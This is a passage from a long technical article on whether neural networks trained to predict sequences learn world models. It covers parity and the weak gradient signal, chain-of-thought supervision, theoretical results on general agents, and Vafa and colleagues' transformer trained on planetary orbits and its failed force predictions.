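| Next-latent | The activations are predictable one step ahead | Any useful prediction of tokens |
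| Both, if the second network receives the next token | The final activations are a belief state | That they store the state in any particular coordinates |

The last entry follows from another of Hong's theorems. Any reversible linear change to the final activations leaves every prediction the same if the output layer is changed to match. A network could therefore store a planet's position as x and y, or as x + y and x − y, with the same loss.

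### What the data cannot determine

Even perfect predictions may be compatible with several mechanisms. Teoh and colleagues mention Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which predicted positions in the sky accurately but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to the Earth as at other times. No one could detect this error from a record of directions alone. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many machines with hidden states can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. All of these machines divide histories into the same whole-future classes, so the data can determine the classes but not which machine produced the sequences.

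Other facts never affect the record. The law of gravitation in the planet example contains only the product GM, so a star twice as heavy in a world where G is half as large would produce the same orbits. A network could predict them perfectly without representing the star's mass or the planet's colour.

The data also don't determine what happens in cases they don't contain. In the cellular automata described earlier, a rule specifies the new value of a cell for each of the eight possible patterns of the cell and its two neighbours. If a record contains only seven of these patterns, two rules fit it perfectly, and they differ only on the eighth. Averaged over the two rules, every learner predicts the eighth correctly half the time. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show more generally that, averaged over all possible rules, no learning method does better than any other on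 cases outside the training data.

The weakness is that the averaging treats a world with simple laws as no more likely than any arbitrary list of outcomes. If the world follows simple laws, a learner that prefers simple rules will do better than average. This preference, called an inductive bias, has to come from the network's design or training procedure, because the loss is the same for every rule that fits the data.

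### What competence at many goals requires

A stronger conclusion is possible for agents, which choose actions in order to reach goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with some probability P. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

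√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and at most 0.024 for n = 1,001.

The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose we want to know how often a robot on a slippery floor succeeds in moving forward. We ask it to try 100 times, and to commit at the start to succeeding either more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A competent robot picks the more likely option. If it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 70, its probability of success on each try is about 0.7.

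Richens and colleagues proved that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent always chooses optimally, its choices can't be used to bound the probabilities. The competence condition may be stricter than necessary, however. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents violated the condition by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe, and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

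The extraction procedure cannot be supplying the dynamics itself, because the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the conditions. This answers the objection that the result is trivial. But the theorem establishes only that the agent's behaviour contains information about the dynamics. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. If two variables change together, the agent can also be optimal at every goal without representing which of them affects the other.

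The theorem offers only indirect support in the case of next-token predictors. A model trained purely on prediction receives no goals, and answering many questions about orbits does not show that it can reach long and varied goals with actions. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps brings a language model closer to the theorem's conditions. Even then, the theorem implies only that a competent agent must have learned the dynamics of its environment, not that training will make a model competent.

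### Predictors with limited computation

The results so far compare models with the true probabilities, which may be impossible to compute in practice. Finzi and colleagues instead ask which predictor is best within a time limit *T*. Among programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code, which consists of the program and the data encoded with it. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can find in the data. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to the same observer.

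Pseudorandom generators are an extreme case, because they expand a short random seed into a much longer string of *n* bits that no fast program can distinguish from true randomness. With unlimited time, a predictor could try every seed until it found the right one, then predict the rest of the string. Finzi and colleagues proved that for fast predictors, the string's time-bounded entropy is almost *n* bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. If such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, a short, exact rule can generate data without any feasible predictor gaining anything from representing that rule.

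A predictor with limited computation sometimes has to represent more than the rule that produced the data. Rule 54 had the highest epiplexity of the three cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues compared. Epiplexity was low for rule 30, which is chaotic, and for rule 15, which produces periodic patterns that the models learned quickly. Estimated epiplexity on rule 54 first rose as the models received more computation, because they had to learn more kinds of shapes and collisions. It dropped abruptly once they had enough computation to generate the intermediate rows, probably by applying the rule. The rule is a much shorter program than a catalogue of shapes, but it takes longer to run.

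A more complicated model of a system is therefore not necessarily closer to a simulation of it. Epiplexity is also defined using the best program that runs within the time limit, but gradient descent may produce a worse one.

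## Why training may miss a solution the network can represent

Gradient descent can miss the best program a network can represent for several reasons. With too little data, the network does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. If the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) stalls, the network does badly even on its training examples. If several functions fit the data equally well, training may settle on one that is right on every new example of the same kind but wrong on other inputs, such as longer ones.

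### Parity as a two-state simulation

The standard example of this gap is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. As in the light-switch example, simulating it requires only one bit of state that flips on every 1.

Weights that compute parity for any one input length are easy to write down. For strings of 40 bits, an attention head that gives all positions equal weight outputs k/40, where k is the number of ones. A feed-forward step with 40 hidden units can then compute a zigzag function that is 0 at every even k and 1 at every odd k. This network works only for 40-bit strings, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer transformer that handles every length with the same weights. Its position codes grow only polynomially with the length, so it could run on inputs of practical size.

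A shortage of data does not cause the difficulty either. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the 40 positions. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination usually finds the subset from slightly more than 40 examples.

### How little the gradient reveals

Gradient descent doesn't solve equations, though. It follows slopes, and for parity the slopes contain almost no information about the target. To see why, write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that the parity of a subset S is the product of its bits:

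χ_S(x) = ∏ x_i, over all i in S

With n positions there are 2^n subsets and therefore 2^n parities. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages to zero. Now take any fixed function f with values between −1 and 1, and define its correlation with a parity as the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all inputs. Because the parities are all uncorrelated with each other, the squared correlations add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

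Σ_S (correlation of f with χ_S)² = average of f² ≤ 1

The average over the 2^n parities is therefore at most 2^−n. For n = 40, this bound is about 10^−12, so a typical correlation is at most about one in a million.

The slope of the log loss depends on the target only through a correlation of this kind. If y is the right answer (+1 or −1), f is the network's score for +1 minus its score for −1, and q is the difference between the two predicted probabilities, then for any weight w

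∂L/∂w = ½ · average of (q · ∂f/∂w) − ½ · average of (y · ∂f/∂w)

The first average is the same for every target. The second is the correlation between the target parity and a function that the current weights determine, so it is typically about a millionth the size of ∂f/∂w. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derived this result in terms of the gradient's variance across targets, and concluded that gradient-based training causes the problem, which would remain no matter how complex the network was.

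In practice, the training program estimates the slope from a batch of B examples, with a random error of about 1/√B. Detecting a slope of one in a million therefore takes about a trillion examples per step. The ten trillion tokens of training text assumed earlier would hold about 240 billion strings of 40 bits with their answers, less than a quarter of the number required for one reliable step.

The calculation relies on no unproved assumption, but it averages over all subsets, so its result may not hold for a network that happens to start with a bias toward the right one. Small subsets are also much easier to learn. In the 500-subtask experiment described earlier, each answer was the parity of three bits out of 100. There are only 161,700 such subsets, and the networks learned the subtasks, typically after a long stretch with little improvement.

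Turning the bound into a proof that training fails is also harder than it looks. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend an earlier theorem that a learner using polynomially many gradients, each with a tiny error, does no better than guessing, but the theorem lets an adversary choose the errors. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that gradients on individual random inputs can contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. An artificially designed network can therefore learn it by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches. No theorem shows that ordinary training must fail on parity, so the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

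Kim and Suzuki trained a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of 32 of the bits in a 64-bit string. They gave it 100,000 strings with the correct answers and applied the layer repeatedly so that it had enough steps. Its loss stopped falling almost immediately, and its output settled near zero for every string, halfway between the two answers. Using several different layers instead did not help.

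### Recording the intermediate states

The same function becomes easy to learn if the training data include the state of the switch after each bit. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the recorded states are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each state depends on only two earlier tokens, the previous state and the latest bit. With about 80 tokens in total, there are roughly 3,000 possible pairs, compared with a trillion subsets.

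Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, turns this idea into a general theorem. It concerns one of the weakest predictors there is, which adds up the earlier tokens with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. On its own, such a predictor can't tell whether exactly one of two bits x and y is 1. But it can if it first writes down an intermediate token:

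- a = 1 if x + y − 2 ≥ 0, so a records whether both bits are 1;
- the answer is 1 if x + y − 2a − 1 ≥ 0.

Any efficient computation can be broken down into a polynomial number of threshold steps like these. If the training sequences record the result of each step, the predictor only has to learn one simple rule per position, and efficient methods for learning such rules have long existed. If the error rate at each step is below ε/T, the chance of any error in T steps is below ε. So every efficiently computable function has a dataset from which even this weak predictor can learn it.

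Malach contrasts this with learning from inputs and final answers alone, where no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function. This limit depends on a cryptographic assumption, usually that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). The assumption is unproved, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't disprove it, because the new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far slower than polynomial time.

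Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a transformer. They arranged the parity as a tree in which every node is the product of two nodes below it, and trained the network to predict every node. A fixed step in the network multiplies two bits, so the network only has to learn which positions to attend to. The gradient clearly distinguishes the right positions because a node multiplied by its two true inputs gives +1 in every example, while a node multiplied by any other pair averages close to zero. With somewhat more than d² examples of d bits, one gradient step from all-zero weights is enough to learn them.

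Scoring every node was not enough by itself in these experiments. A network that had to build on its own earlier outputs during training got many intermediate nodes right but never learned the final answer, because errors low in the tree corrupted everything above them. A network that received the true earlier nodes as inputs solved the task, as did one that built on its own outputs but blanked out each level of the tree until the level below gave informative results. Standard next-token training avoids the problem because it supplies the true earlier tokens.

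The drawback is that someone has to supply the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a function requires its length complexity, and shows that using fewer tokens makes learning harder. If each token may be the parity of up to k earlier ones, about n/k tokens are enough to compute the parity of n bits, but the difficulty of learning each token by gradient methods grows exponentially with k.

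The approach also works on a more practical task. Malach trained an attention-free network with 775 million weights on four-digit multiplications with the steps written out. It gave the exact product for 96.9% of new pairs, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, then the leading language model, without such training. A transformer with 70 million weights, trained on the same worked steps, got only 72% of the digits right, so the choice and size of the network still mattered.

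*Position* (2025) derives Malach's theorem from a broader account of functions built from parts that each depend on few inputs. It conjectures that chain of thought helps because it splits a problem into such parts.

A recorded orbit provides the same kind of supervision, because it lists the planet's position at every interval, so the network has to learn only one short step. The force within that step is not recorded, but it varies smoothly with position, so its effect is clear in the data. Learning is much harder if the data give only a starting state and a distant result. Finzi and colleagues' models, which had to predict rule 30 after 48 unrecorded steps, made no progress.

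### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Even if the gradient points the right way, the target weights may be hard to hit. The relevant property is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if someone flipped them. Averaged over all inputs of n bits, this gives

as(f) = average over x of (number of bits i for which flipping x_i changes f(x))

For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For majority, a flip can change the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal, and the average sensitivity grows only as √n. At 40 bits, it is about 5, compared with 40 for parity.

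A transformer has difficulty with sensitive functions because attention averages over positions. In the 40-bit construction, flipping one bit changes the average by only 1/40, and the zigzag has to amplify that into a switch between odd and even. It amplifies errors in the weights just as much. If the weight that scales the average is 2.5% too large, 20 ones count as 20.5, and the output is halfway between odd and even. The same error in a network for majority can affect only strings with exactly 20 ones, which are about one in eight of all 40-bit strings.

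Weights that compute parity sit at a narrow, steep minimum of the loss, and the weights around them do little better than guessing. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, proves that transformers that fit highly sensitive functions must lie at such minima. In the paper's experiments, the loss around the trained weights became steeper for parity as the inputs got longer, but hardly changed for majority.

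In June 2026, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a related result about transformers with random weights. They call a string sensitivity-zero if no single flip changes the output. With probability 1, a randomly initialized transformer with L layers and vectors of length D has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

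sensitivity-zero strings of length N, for every sufficiently large N. Parity has none. The weights that compute it with a fixed margin of confidence at all lengths therefore take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, and random initialization will almost surely miss them. This is a real bias of the design. A function chosen completely at random has a sensitivity-zero string only about 63% of the time.

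The theorem is weaker evidence about training than it may seem. A randomly drawn slope also has zero probability of being exactly 2, yet gradient descent easily fits a line with that slope. Kövér and colleagues' result also excludes the function that repeats the first bit, but their transformers reliably learned that function at moderate lengths. They acknowledge that a "sufficiently large" input length may exceed those used in practice. For a network with 4 layers and vectors of length 256, the formula gives more strings than exist at lengths up to about 200, so the guarantee can apply only to longer strings.

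But their experiments support the existence of this bias at ordinary lengths. Random transformers were even less sensitive than the theorem requires, and some of this tendency remained after training. Trained networks reached the right pattern of sensitivities for majority but not for parity.

How much this matters for simulation depends on the system. One wrong bit can reverse the final state of a light switch, but a small change in a planet's position changes its next position only slightly. The sensitivity results cover yes-or-no functions of random bits, so they don't apply directly to orbits, and they give no reason to expect a single step of an orbit to be hard to learn.

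### Targets that gradient descent provably learns

For some targets, theory guarantees success. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, consider targets of the form

f*(X) = σ(V* X S*)

where the columns of X are the input vectors at D positions. S* averages a fixed set of K positions for each output, V* multiplies the result by a matrix, and σ is either nothing or a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero. One example is a ring of cells in which each new value depends on the average of the cell and its two neighbours, much as heat spreads around a metal ring. This is a simple update rule for a physical system, learned one step at a time.

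They proved that a one-layer transformer, starting from all-zero weights, recovers both matrices. After T steps of size η, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount proportional to K·D⁴/(ηT). No better rate is possible in their setting. At a fixed step size, doubling the number of positions, D, therefore requires 16 times as many steps to reach the same excess loss. The trained network also does almost as well as the target function on inputs from other distributions, if those inputs are not too large on average. In their experiment with a ring of 20 cells, the attention weights converged to about one third for each cell and its two neighbours, as they should.

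The proof assumes an easier setting than real training. Attention depends only on position, the inputs are random Gaussian numbers, and each step uses the exact average loss instead of an estimate from a batch. But the experiments used batches and still matched the predicted rate. The important difference from parity is that each relevant input has its own visible effect on the output, so the gradient identifies it from the start.

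Even when the best predictor is known, finding weights that implement it can be computationally hard. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that receives several sequences from a random two-state system and predicts the last state of a new sequence. The system's transition probabilities change from prompt to prompt. They used attention without softmax and rewrote the loss in a larger set of variables, where it has a single minimum with an exact formula. For sequences of two states, they could convert this minimum back into weights. For longer sequences, they proved that the conversion is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Because this result concerns the hardest cases for a single simplified layer, it doesn't show that training usually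 fails on such systems.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

The broadest test of how well theory predicts training is the October 2026 comparison by Altabaa and colleagues. They worked out what seven theories of what transformers can do imply for 19 tasks, then trained networks on those tasks. The tasks included majority, parity, binary addition, looking up an item by its position, matching brackets, and finding whether a path connects two points in a network of links. One theory classes a task as easy if it belongs to TC⁰, the circuit class that contains everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass.

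They trained the same small transformer on every task, with 4 layers and vectors of 256 numbers. Input sizes ranged from 8 to 256 and training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples. They ran each setting from five random starts, always for the same number of training steps. They counted a task as learned if, at the largest size, at least one run scored 90% on a scale where guessing scores zero. This standard is generous because the other four runs could fail.

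The TC⁰ theory called 17 of the 19 tasks easy, and the networks learned only 8 of these. The results for all seven theories were:

| Theory | What it emphasises | "Easy" predictions that were right | "Hard" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention to one earlier position at a time | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits without counting | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits with majority gates | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
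| C-RASP | Counting over the input so far | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| BAPO | Limited information from earlier to later tokens | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | Effect of single-bit flips | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |

In total, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions (85%) were right, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. The networks failed on 11 of the 19, so predicting "hard" for every task would have been right 58% of the time. The "hard" predictions did much better than that because if no suitable weights exist, no training run can succeed. "Easy" in the TC⁰ theory only means that nothing rules the task out. C-RASP did better because its "easy" tasks come with explicit and fairly simple weights.

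A theory can be right that a task is hard to learn but wrong about why. Several theories predicted failure on parity because their idealised transformers cannot compute it, although real ones can. Altabaa and colleagues found that the networks failed even on their training data. With 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%. There are only 256 different 8-bit strings, so each appeared hundreds of times, yet the networks did little better than guessing. They failed because the optimizer stalled, not because of a lack of data or a lack of weights that compute parity.

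They think sensitivity comes closest to the true cause, and the evidence fits the general mechanism. But the proofs described above don't cover this case. At 8 bits, the bound on the average squared correlation is 1/256, which is not especially small, and the theorem about random weights concerns much longer strings. The failure may be partly due to the particular training recipe.

Some of the other failures had simpler remedies. Networks got better at binary addition with more data, though results varied widely between random starts. They learned to retrieve two or three bits and check whether all were 1 at sizes of 16 to 64, which also seemed to need only more examples. They could not learn to say whether two points were linked when trained only on the final answer, but they succeeded when the training data labelled every link. This remedy also works for parity.

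### Simplicity bias and delayed generalization

When several functions fit the training data, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias. Simplicity bias is a preference for simple functions, and one measure of simplicity is low sensitivity. This bias helps if the true rule is simple by the same measure. A smooth law of motion has low sensitivity, but parity does not, even though it has a very short description.

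The network's design also affects the preference. In a second set of experiments, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them at sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of network size and position code. When brackets were nested at most four deep, networks that had learned to match them at every training size mostly failed on longer strings. With unlimited nesting and one kind of bracket, only one combination succeeded, in one of five runs, and it used no position code. Other tasks needed other codes. All these networks could fit short inputs, so the training data alone did not determine how they handled long ones.

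Training data can also leave part of a function undetermined without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate one layer of an image-recognition network on pictures of handwritten digits. The transformer recovered the layer's averaging pattern except at the edges of the pictures, where any weights would have done equally well because the pixels are almost always blank.

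Training can change which function a network computes long after the network fits its training data. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, and kept half of the entries for testing. In one run, accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach that level. They called this delayed generalization "grokking."

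The usual explanation involves weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. A network can fit the table by memorising it or by learning the rule. Memorising is often faster but takes larger weights in total, so weight decay keeps favouring the rule after the prediction loss has almost reached zero. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They found that it represented numbers as angles and added them with trigonometric identities. This mechanism had developed gradually while test accuracy was still poor, and accuracy improved suddenly when the network lost what it had memorised.

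In grokking, the network does fit its training data, which it never did on parity. But because it may generalise much later, a failed test shows only what the network has learned by that point in training. Anyone who had stopped Power's run after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

### What more parameters, data and steps can repair

Whether a larger training run closes the gap depends on the cause. More parameters help if the network is too small to hold the solution or has too few layers to compute it in one pass. They don't help much with the missing signal for parity, because the bound of 2^−n applies to each weight separately. They also make memorising easier, which reduces the pressure to learn a rule.

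More data helps when the existing examples fit more than one function, but only if the new examples rule out wrong ones. In the earlier example of circular orbits, adding a few ellipses would help even though adding a million more circles would not. For parity, larger batches make the gradient less noisy, but the number of examples required still doubles with each additional bit in the string. Including the intermediate states in the training data avoids this growth.

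More training steps help when the loss is falling slowly, as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, or when weight decay is still replacing a memorised table. They also give the network more time to learn rare skills. But if the signal is smaller than the noise, more steps mostly move the weights at random. These cases can be hard to tell apart during training, because the loss on a small parity also stays flat for a long time before it drops.

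Large language models have far more of all three than Altabaa and colleagues' small networks, but they did not do uniformly better. The researchers tested five of them on 17 of the tasks, with up to 128 items and without written reasoning. The models succeeded reliably only at checking whether every bit was 1 and whether a link was present. They failed on majority and on looking up an item by its position, which the small networks had learned. When GPT-5 could reason in writing, it solved most of the tasks at every size. Its training included reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so we can't tell from this result how much of the ability next-token prediction alone would have produced.

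## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Much of the debate over whether prediction leads to physics is about one experiment, in which Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers retrained it to output the force on a planet, it got the forces badly wrong. This is weaker evidence against a learned simulation than it first appears, because some of the failure has other explanations and the orbits gave the network little reason to learn about forces.

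### What the network had to predict

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass, and the orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units. Half of the sequences recorded the positions once a week and the other half every six months, with a token at the start to indicate which. Each sequence held 1,000 positions, and the training set totaled 20 billion tokens. The transformer had 12 layers and 109 million weights, and was trained for 25 passes over the data.

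The transformer's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen, but a predictor that ignored gravity could score that high too. For a planet in the middle of these ranges, 21 units from a star of 2.75 solar masses, the star's pull shifts the planet from a straight path by less than a hundredth of a bin in a week, so ignoring gravity would make little difference. In six months the shift is about four bins, but the orbit is so large that a straight-line prediction would still have an R² of about 0.99999.

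The longer forecasts are better evidence. At 100 records ahead, the network's squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position. The planet in the example covers most of its orbit in 100 half-year records, so the network must have learned the shape and timing of orbits in some form.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the network, which means they continued its training on a new task, and examined how it generalised. If a network organises its inputs by the true state of the system, then after fine-tuning on a few labelled examples, its answers should depend only on that state.

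The simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. The moves "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A network first learns to predict the walker's next move from long sequences of moves, and the probe then has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends.
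3. Let the copy label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Let m_D(x) be the label that a copy fine-tuned on dataset D gives to sequence x, and φ(x) the true state after x. The probe produces two scores, for respecting state (R-IB) and for distinguishing it (D-IB):

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

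The probabilities are averages over random datasets and random pairs of sequences. Two different positions have the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner often gives them the same answer. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that always gives the same answer respects state perfectly, and one that guesses at random distinguishes states well.

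They applied the probe to the line and to Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's. They compared networks trained on next-move prediction with networks of the same design that started the probe with random weights:

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
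| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello. But training on Othello games did not improve its R-IB and lowered its D-IB. On the line, it did worse than the LSTM and Mamba-2, which carry a running state from token to token. This fits the earlier point that a transformer can reread past moves, so it doesn't need to keep such a state.

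Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves are legal next. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. All five network designs scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, in both tasks. They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal next moves often matched those of the true board exactly.

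But the networks still carried information about the rest of the board. The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict, after every move, which player had more tiles. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. Legal moves don't determine who has more tiles, so the network had learned something else about the board from training on next moves, and could reuse it. A network can therefore score poorly on the probe and still have learned a good deal of usable information about the state.

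### Asking the network for forces

The researchers made 100 small datasets and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The label was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state (relative position, relative velocity and the two masses). The researchers compared the copies with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state as input. The copies often produced similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

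They then fine-tuned the network to predict force directly, using the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded positions and had it predict the force at the rest. They rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1. Many of the predicted forces had the wrong direction or length. An oracle that used the forces from the two most similar labelled states did well.

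This failure is odd because the task requires hardly any physics. The Earth's orbit is almost a circle, so after rescaling, the right answer is an arrow of constant length that points at the Sun, and the positions of the planet and the Sun are enough to draw it. The network's forecasts show that it handles positions accurately, so the failure suggests that fine-tuning on a handful of labels per orbit did not make good use of the position information. The oracle had a much easier task because it received positions as plain numbers, and nearby positions have nearby numbers.

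In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. The true law is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found the true law every time.

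All five samples came from one fine-tuned network with fixed weights, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search can easily return a different bad fit for each sample. The five formulas show that the network had not learned the inverse-square law for this task. They don't show that it switches between five laws of gravity, although people often describe the result that way.

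An appendix describes a small test of three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt did not identify these numbers as forces. The masses are constant within an orbit, so a model that guessed the inverse-square law would have needed to fit only one constant. Most predictions across five solar systems were poor. All three companies have since replaced these models, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

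### Could the network have known the masses?

The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the planet's path is practically independent of its mass. Its acceleration depends on the star's mass and its distance from the star, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit. In these simulations, planets did not pull on each other, so a planet's mass could not show up in its neighbours' paths either. It could only show up in the wobble of the star. The median planet in the data has a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass. At 21 units from a star of 2.75 solar masses, it would move the star by about a two-hundredth of a bin. The masses varied by a factor of 10,000, but for most of these planets no method could recover the mass from the recorded positions.

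Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. One known force at a known distance fixes the product of the masses, and the forces along the rest of the orbit then follow from the inverse-square law. But the network did not receive these labels as part of its input. The task therefore tested memory as well as physics, because the network had to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 test orbits in its weights during fine-tuning and recall the right one later.

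Another difficulty is that, with these ranges of mass and distance, the strongest forces are about two billion times the weakest. If fine-tuning minimises the squared error, a few systems with heavy, close planets determine almost all of the loss, and the network can predict the others badly with little effect on the loss. The oracle avoids this problem because it looks up answers instead of minimising a loss.

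A second version of the experiment removes much of the mass problem. The researchers trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, both moving around their common centre of mass. The masses can be worked out from the positions in this data, because the ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The results were nearly as bad as before, and symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

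Even so, the masses may have been hard to infer from many of the sequences. These bodies are so light that they orbit very slowly. At a typical separation of 21 units, one orbit takes almost 1,000 years, and a weekly sequence of 500 records covers about 1% of it. Over that time, gravity bends each body's path by only one or two bins. The six-monthly sequences cover about a quarter of an orbit, so they contain much more information. The missing masses therefore can't explain the whole failure, and they don't affect the arrows for our own solar system, where the rescaling removed them.

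### Coordinates cut into 7,000 bins

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the tokens, because the network has to learn from the data which coordinate bins are neighbours. In the vectors that Vafa and colleagues' trained network assigned to its tokens, they searched for a direction that follows the order of the coordinates. The best direction gave an R² of about 0.86. The network had learned roughly where each bin was, but in its representation, points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds.

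To study the effect of bin size, they trained small transformers on a point that swings back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the shortfall from a perfect map was

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed at the largest amounts, while cutting the bins to 128 greatly improved the map. Lengthening the token vectors beyond about eight made little difference. Fewer bins also make the predictions coarser, so the best number balances the quality of the map against the precision of the predictions.

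Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a deal breaker on the grounds that a network can't calculate a planet's distance from the star without locating the planet. They measured the map in the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, and later layers can correct it. The long forecasts couldn't be accurate if the network kept confusing nearby positions. But a poor map at the input does make it harder to learn a smooth function of position from a few labels, which was the task in the force test.

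Giving the network plain coordinates avoids the problem, but errors again build up rapidly, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. This taught the network to handle slightly inaccurate inputs, which it needs to do because its own predictions are always slightly inaccurate. With a moderate amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

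### Two past positions or a hundred

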